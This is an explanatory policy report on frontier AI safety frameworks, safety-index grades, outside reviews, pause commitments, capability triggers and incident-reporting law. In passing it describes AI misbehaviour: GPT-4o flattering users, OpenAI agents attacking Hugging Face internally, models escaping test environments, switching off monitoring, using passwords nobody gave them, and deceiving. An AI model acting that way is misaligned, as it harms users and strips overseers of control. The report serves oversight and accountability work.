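Sources differ on how many companies failed to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR counts 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one, which leaves eight. The additional two are IBM and Samsung.

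Publishing a document was only part of what the companies had promised. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of the commitments, according to a press release republished as Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta was one of the group's examples, even though it had published a framework on time.

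### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

Low scores were to be expected, because AI companies have decades less experience than the nuclear industry and could hardly match its standards. A better comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied the best provision in the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the missing provisions are ordinary management practices that require no new research, such as appointing a senior risk officer or having internal auditors check the work.

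The wording of these promises leaves companies a lot of freedom. Most say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and several judge their own risks relative to those of competitors. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. Conversely, a company with strong internal safeguards but a short framework would score too low. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, because it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

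### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Since December 2024 it has published four editions of an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades the leading companies and FLI recommends improvements.

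In the first edition, Anthropic received a C, and the other five companies received a D+ or worse, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The latest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026):

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
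|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers how well a company is preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. No company has a grade above D+ for it, although FLI has raised the subject in every edition.

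OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clearly improved since 2024. But between December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta's overall grade rose, while four companies' grades fell. Some of these changes may be trivial. For example, OpenAI scored 2.28 in July, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

Companies have most clearly done what FLI asked by answering its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies did so for the first time in December 2025. Their answers gave the graders more information, but filling in a questionnaire takes much less effort than changing how a company develops its models.

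Companies have moved away from what FLI wants on pausing. The July 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three of these four had the highest overall grades, so a company can score better than others even after weakening its promises.

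The grades do not reliably show whether companies follow recommendations, because a company can carry one out without its grade changing, and its grade can rise for unrelated reasons. The number of indicators has also changed, from 33 in an earlier edition described by Stelling and colleagues to 37 in the July 2026 edition. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves.

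Other graders also rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta above Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because it scored only the frameworks and Meta's was more explicit. FLI, which also considers companies' research and other practices, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Both rankings may be accurate for what they measure, but a company can quote whichever one makes it look better.

To find out whether companies follow FLI's advice, someone would have to list every recommendation from one edition and record what each company had done about it by the next edition. GAO does this for federal agencies in a public database.

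### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. A model able to do research without people could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6.

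METR reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material from Anthropic. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

METR had three main criticisms. The survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". And the report left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before it replaced researchers. METR asked for a larger survey with better questions, and for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

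METR wrote a second review to account for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drops the complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence but keeps the advice on the survey and the criticism about faster research. Anthropic can correct a miscounted answer in minutes, but a better survey has to wait for a later report, by which time reviewers of any kind tend to lose track of their advice.

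This exchange was still more useful than most exchanges between inquiries and government departments. The reviewers saw private evidence, published their disagreement and left both versions of their review online. They also showed that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor, which a single grade would not show. However, METR depended on Anthropic for access and could not require the company to do anything.

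Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in autumn 2026 to let evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this had begun. These evaluators could check whether the company keeps its promises, which reviewers of published documents usually cannot do.

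### OpenAI's review of an over-flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, had noticed a problem by Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

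The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's short first explanation "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, is an after-action review, although the company doesn't call it one. Willison (2025) compared this second explanation to a good engineering review of a service failure.

OpenAI traced the fault to how it had trained the model. During one stage of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on whether users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

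OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem, although some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

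| What OpenAI promised | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Yes, if OpenAI publishes the results |
| Treat bad behaviour, such as deception, as a reason to block a release | Hardly, because blocked releases usually stay secret |
| Give more weight to the judgement of expert testers | No |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | Partly, but OpenAI promised this only "in some cases" |
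| Improve its standard tests and user trials | Only in part |
| Announce updates and explain their known limitations | Yes |

OpenAI appears to have kept the first promise. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, its safety documentation included results from a sycophancy test. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, but the results suggest that it changed both its testing and its model.

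The promise to block releases matters more and is much harder to verify. In April OpenAI ignored warnings from its own experts because users liked the model. A sycophancy test makes such a warning harder to ignore, but somebody must still decide to delay a popular product. The commercial pressure also continued. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many had complained.

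Like the small teams in the debriefing experiments, OpenAI could fix the fault it had found. But its review set no deadlines for most of its changes, named nobody responsible for them and gave no outside body the job of asking about them later.

### How companies have revised their frameworks

Companies can also change the promise. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that both had become weaker in places, without a clear explanation:

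- In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this with a statement that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.
- Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

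Some of these changes may have been sensible, for example if a company learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplified its public document while keeping stricter rules internally. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitments unless it gives its reasons.

Anthropic did publish a long explanation when it made a larger change, removing the promise to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its framework in February 2026. It argued that a company that stops alone loses its influence over the others, and that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei's November essay makes the same basic case. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

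Critics reply that every leading company can make this argument at once. If each one measures its risk against its rivals, one company's lower standards make the next company's look acceptable, and standards can fall everywhere without anyone deciding to lower them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Both sides are describing a problem that no company can solve alone. This is a good argument for rules that bind everyone, but a weak reason to trust voluntary promises in the meantime, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing.

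Revisions also distort any count of kept promises, because a company's implementation rate rises if it drops the promises it was going to break. A follow-up body should therefore judge the company against the original text and record withdrawn promises separately.

### What the law now enforces

SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their required frameworks to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This addresses the complaint about unexplained revisions, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. The law also gives companies a reason to write less, since a vague promise is harder to break.

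Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues judged the company's older voluntary framework to be more comprehensive, so some of Anthropic's most ambitious promises may be outside the document that the state can enforce.

The European Union does more to control what a framework contains. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but is still bound by the duties, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

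| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Who decides what it promises | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | The company, within set criteria |
| If the company breaks it | Bad publicity | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | It can no longer rely on the code to show that it obeys the Act |

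### Anthropic's training delay

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic chose on its own to delay its next model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

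Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected it to delay the arrival of dangerous AI by much less. Their model gave a median delay of 2 to 3 days, though they thought this slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The main reason for the gap is that Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving methods and existing models, then use what they learn when pretraining begins. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might just have reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, an employee would probably expose it.

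The forecast depends on a model of how AI research speeds itself up, and nobody can yet test that model. The forecasters also favour a much longer, internationally agreed slowdown, so they have a reason to regard six weeks as too little. But even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by five times as long as they forecast, the postponement would be about two weeks.

Amodei said, however, that Anthropic needed the time mostly to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Six weeks of good security work could make theft much harder without slowing AI progress. Judging whether the delay achieved its purpose would require comparing the company's security and the model's alignment in January with what they were in November. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to do this.

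Anthropic also announced a shorter wait that could have more effect on the pace of AI. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress they expect would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Anthropic has so far adopted the rule only as an experiment.

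## How to write AI safety recommendations that can be followed

Anthropic's 14-day rule is easy to check because it specifies who must wait, for how long and after what event. Few companies would reject a request that developers "test their models better before release", but nobody could show that a company had ignored it, because it lacks such details.

### Six choices and the evidence for them

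| Choice | Suggested practice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to address | A body that can act with its own money and powers, and one office-holder within it | Fairly strong for the power to act. Weaker for naming an official, which rests on a few failures such as Exercise Alice |
| How many to make | Few enough for the recipient to cost and schedule each one | Weak. Chile's busiest bodies did only six points worse, and overload explains just part of that |
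| What counts as done | A document, test result or changed system that an outsider can inspect | Strong as a way to get an honest count, untested as a way to get more done |
| Who replies, and when | The responsible official, in public, by a set date | Weak on its own. HHS had to reply to GAO about its data network and still finished none of the work |
| Who checks | A permanent body that the recipient does not control | Strong for accuracy, mixed for whether checking causes action |
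| What follows a refusal | Published reasons, and a condition for reopening the question | Almost no evidence either way |

An AI company can test its own models and protect its model weights without anyone's consent, so a reviewer can reasonably ask it to do both. A request for a long pause should go to governments, even though they act more slowly.

Consulting the recipient can weaken a recommendation. A reviewer can guard against this by publishing the first draft beside the final one, with a reason for each change. The reviewer can also object if others weaken the recommendations later. In February 2026 the NTSB told House committee leaders that their bill on the helicopter collision near Washington would not implement many of the Board's recommendations, including one on collision-warning equipment (NTSB 2026). By late March the lawmakers had accepted the Board's technical help and revised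 the bill, according to a later NTSB statement. Because the Board had already published its recommendations, anyone could compare the bill with them.

The British government considers six months a realistic time to reply to a public inquiry, although a Lords committee wanted three. Ireton describes how the inquiry into child sexual abuse enforced its own six-month limit. If an institution published no plan, the inquiry sent a formal request, and could then compel a witness statement under threat of criminal penalties. Outside reviewers of AI companies have no such power, but they can publish a list of the companies that have not replied.

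Some recommendations should be refused, and the American rail regulator could argue that train control was one of them because of its cost. A refusal is useful when officials name the fact it depends on. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, he could also have said what evidence would change his mind, such as a model escaping from its test environment. The incidents of summer 2026 would then have met his own condition.

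### A version for one company

Suppose that a company's safety framework promises "appropriate testing" before release. An outside reviewer could recommend this instead:

| Part | Text of the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Addressee | The chief executive, who will make one senior officer responsible within 14 days |
| Action | Before a new model operates outside a test environment, have an outside evaluator test whether it can carry out serious cyberattacks or evade the company's monitoring. Give the evaluator 15 working days and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests |
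| Proof of completion | A report signed by the evaluator, listing its tests, results and access, and anything the company asked it to remove |
| Trigger and deadline | Test every new model that beats the company's previous best on an agreed set of tests. Also test the most capable model in use every six months, starting by 31 March 2027 |
| Duty to reply | Within 30 days, publish an acceptance with a start date or a refusal with reasons |
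| Checker | Once a year, a second outside organisation compares the company's records of models in use with the evaluator's reports and publishes any gaps |
| Review date | 30 September 2027. The original text stands until the company publishes a replacement and explains the change |

The wording covers models that only the company's own staff use, because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI. The figure of 15 working days is a guess, and the reviewer should ask evaluators and the company whether it is enough time.

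A company may meet a measurable request while neglecting its purpose. For example, it could obtain its signed report every time by hiring an evaluator who runs easy tests. The evaluator should therefore choose the tests and state which dangers the tests could not rule out. The report should also describe the evaluator's greatest worry about the model that no test measured. OpenAI's expert testers had that kind of worry about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

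### A version for a legislature

California already defines a "large frontier developer" in SB 53, and its Department of Technology already reviews that law's thresholds. An amendment could build on both:

> (a) Screening. A large frontier developer shall run the Department of Technology's screening tests on every new or materially changed model before the model operates outside a test environment.
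>
> (b) Evaluation. If a model exceeds the Department's reference score on any screening test, the developer shall not release it, or let it operate outside a test environment, until a certified evaluator has tested it for dangerous capabilities and sent a signed report to the developer and the Department.
>
> (c) Fixed dates. By 1 January and 1 July each year, the developer shall obtain the same evaluation of its most capable model, whatever that model's screening scores.
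>
> (d) Reply. Within 10 days of receiving a report, and before any release, the developer shall tell the Department in writing what it will do about each of the evaluator's recommendations and by when, or why it refuses.
>
> (e) Publication. Within 30 days of receiving the reply, the Department shall publish it with the report. The Department may withhold passages that contain trade secrets or would help someone cause serious harm, but shall mark each omission and state whether the evaluator's conclusions depend on it.
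>
> (f) Checking. Each year the State Auditor shall inspect a sample of complete test records and report to the Legislature on whether developers and the Department have complied.
>
> (g) Revision. The Department shall revise the tests and reference scores every six months. If it misses a revision, the restrictions in subdivision (b) apply to every new model, whatever its scores, until the Department completes one.
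>
> (h) Review. By 1 January 2029 the State Auditor shall report on whether the evaluations have changed what developers release.

Subdivision (g) makes the rule stricter if officials fall behind, so companies would have a reason to press the Department to finish its revision. Delay usually has the opposite effect, as when Britain's readiness board stopped meeting and the unfinished work on Cygnus lapsed. But one late revision could leave a small number of evaluators with far more models than they can test.

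The draft does not let the state block a model's release, so a developer could refuse every recommendation in writing and release the model the next day. If the evaluator has found that the model can help someone build a weapon, publication weeks later would do little to protect people. A legislature with enough votes should add a power to delay release, as the three bills before Congress would. Even without that power, the law would produce a record of what companies knew.

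The industry's main objection is likely to be secrecy. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the trade group NetChoice, which argued that compulsory audits in an earlier federal draft could put trade secrets at risk. This is a fair concern, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a partial answer. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster, but METR kept the right to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot judge evidence they have not seen, so subdivision (f) gives the complete records to an auditor.

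### Why a high implementation rate can mislead

Suppose that a reviewer makes the same 48 recommendations to two companies. Forty are minor and eight are important. The reviewer estimates the expected benefit of each as

expected benefit = chance that the danger arises × harm prevented if it does

A minor recommendation might have a 10% chance of preventing 10 units of harm, which is worth 1 point. An important one might have a 5% chance of preventing 500 units, which is worth 25 points. Together, 40 minor recommendations and 8 important ones are worth 40 + 200 = 240 points.

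| | Minor items done | Important items done | Implementation rate | Share of expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 36 of 40 | 4 of 8 | 40 / 48 = 83% | 136 / 240 = 57% |
| Company B | 20 of 40 | 7 of 8 | 27 / 48 = 56% | 195 / 240 = 81% |

Company A has the better implementation rate, but Company B has probably prevented more harm. That holds only if an important item has more than about 5.3 times the weight of a minor one, so a company could win the comparison by arguing over the weights. The reviewer should set the weights before anyone starts work, and publish both columns.

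"Half done" is also ambiguous, because half a security system may protect nothing. If Company A had started all eight important items and finished none, it could report that it had "fully or partly addressed" 44 of 48 items, or 92%. If the unfinished items protected nothing, the company would have earned only 36 of the 240 points, or 15%.

### Dates, triggers and a doubling time of 3.6 months

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the growth over t months is 2^(t/3.6):

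| Period | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, SB 53's usual deadline for reporting an incident | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 90 days, the NTSB's usual deadline for a reply | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months, the British government's reply to an inquiry | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year, SB 53's review of its thresholds | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 4 years, GAO's measure until 2024 | 13.3 | about 10,000 times |

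A recommendation about a particular model's weaknesses could be obsolete before an auditor on a four-year cycle first checks whether it was followed. The trend in time horizons is unlikely to hold exactly for four years, though, and a model with a tenfold longer time horizon is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

A trigger tied to measured capabilities avoids this problem, because the duty begins when the technology reaches a certain point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed something similar in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The debate that followed exposed several ways triggers fail.

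Pretraining loss can miss real progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Computing power has the same weakness. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. A duty that applied only to models above that threshold would not cover them.

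Companies can also manipulate a measure. Perplexity, another way to express loss, is

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p is zero even once, perplexity is infinite. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would therefore appear hopeless and pass under any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, as one part of a wider set of rules.

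Two companies' numbers may not be comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them seem closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for its original time horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set. Replacing these tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. A legislature that requires a test by law should therefore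 also fund the test's replacement.

Finally, somebody has to declare that a developer has exceeded the limit. Pachocki's proposal has the outline of a good recommendation, but it names no adjudicator, as Larsen and colleagues point out. It also sets no exact limit, and people could disagree about whether its example of a milestone, a successor to current ways of monitoring models' reasoning, had been reached.

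Fixed dates have none of these weaknesses, because nobody can dispute whether 1 July has arrived. But a date can fall months after a dangerous advance. Using both is usually safest, with the duty starting at whichever comes first, as in the two drafts above.

A trigger also needs to come early enough to leave time to respond. If safeguards take six months to build, time horizons will grow about 3.2-fold in that time. A company that expected serious danger at a time horizon of 100 hours would have to start building safeguards when time horizons reached about 31 hours (100 / 3.2).

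### Reporting AI incidents

Tests before release cannot find every danger, and companies hold most of the information about what happens afterwards. Several governments therefore require incident reports, but their rules differ on what companies must report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main rules. The European Union's AI Act covers harm that has already happened, with deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California also allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of an incident, which New York has adopted, also includes some deception that has not yet caused harm.

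In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report incidents. Penalties would be up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. But the department would also set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and others, so the definition of a reportable incident could end up as narrow as California's.

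The biggest gap in current rules is near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which studies incident reporting in nine American industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule limited to major harm would have missed more than 99% of the reported incidents that the hospital could learn from.

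Companies can use vague definitions and exemptions to avoid reporting incidents. Some American states once let companies keep quiet about a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies did so even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Defining an AI incident by what the model did would be safer than defining it by how much risk the company thinks the model created. A law could list events such as a model leaving a test environment, using a password nobody had given it, or switching off monitoring.

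Reports can help people learn or help a regulator punish, but one system rarely does both well, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. American aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a confidential system that has received more than two million reports since 1975. Railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 rail companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and there are almost no trade unions to help run it. For AI, it seems better to require reports of serious events and also run a confidential system for employees and users. Users matter because automated monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people had reported 38.3% of failures.

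Few of these proposals cover what happens after a report arrives. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes one exception, a draft for the 2027 defence act that would have the Pentagon track and fix AI incidents as well as collect reports of them.

### An independent investigator for AI

An AI investigator modelled on the NTSB would lack several things that the Board relies on:

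- **A duty to investigate.** Congress requires the Board to investigate every civil aviation accident. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system investigates its own incidents, with no specific duty to report the result, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).
- **Recorders.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators would need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Companies would have to keep all of this in a usable form.
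- **A clear unit to count.** A plane crash is one event. If thousands of copies of a model make the same mistake, it is unclear whether that is one incident or thousands.
- **Legal protection.** The law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

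AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators, because they could run the same model on the same inputs many times, change one condition and see whether the failure recurs. This would work only if the company had kept the exact version of the model and enough of the setup it ran in to recreate the event.

People also disagree about how much power an investigator should have. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an agency that could obtain any information it needed and require AI companies to carry out its security recommendations. But *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, as aviation does, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. An investigator with binding powers might also have to criticise its own earlier orders.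 And since companies could not refuse a bad recommendation, the investigator would have to weigh costs, which the NTSB does not do.

Regulators with the power to make binding rules can still be slow. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US nuclear regulator, which could make its own rules, started a research programme and issued new fire safety rules in 1980. At the current pace, AI time horizons would double almost 17 times in five years. It would be better for the investigator to publish its recommendations and for a separate regulator to adopt or reject each one within 30 days, with reasons. If the regulator missed the deadline, an urgent recommendation would take effect until the regulator decided.
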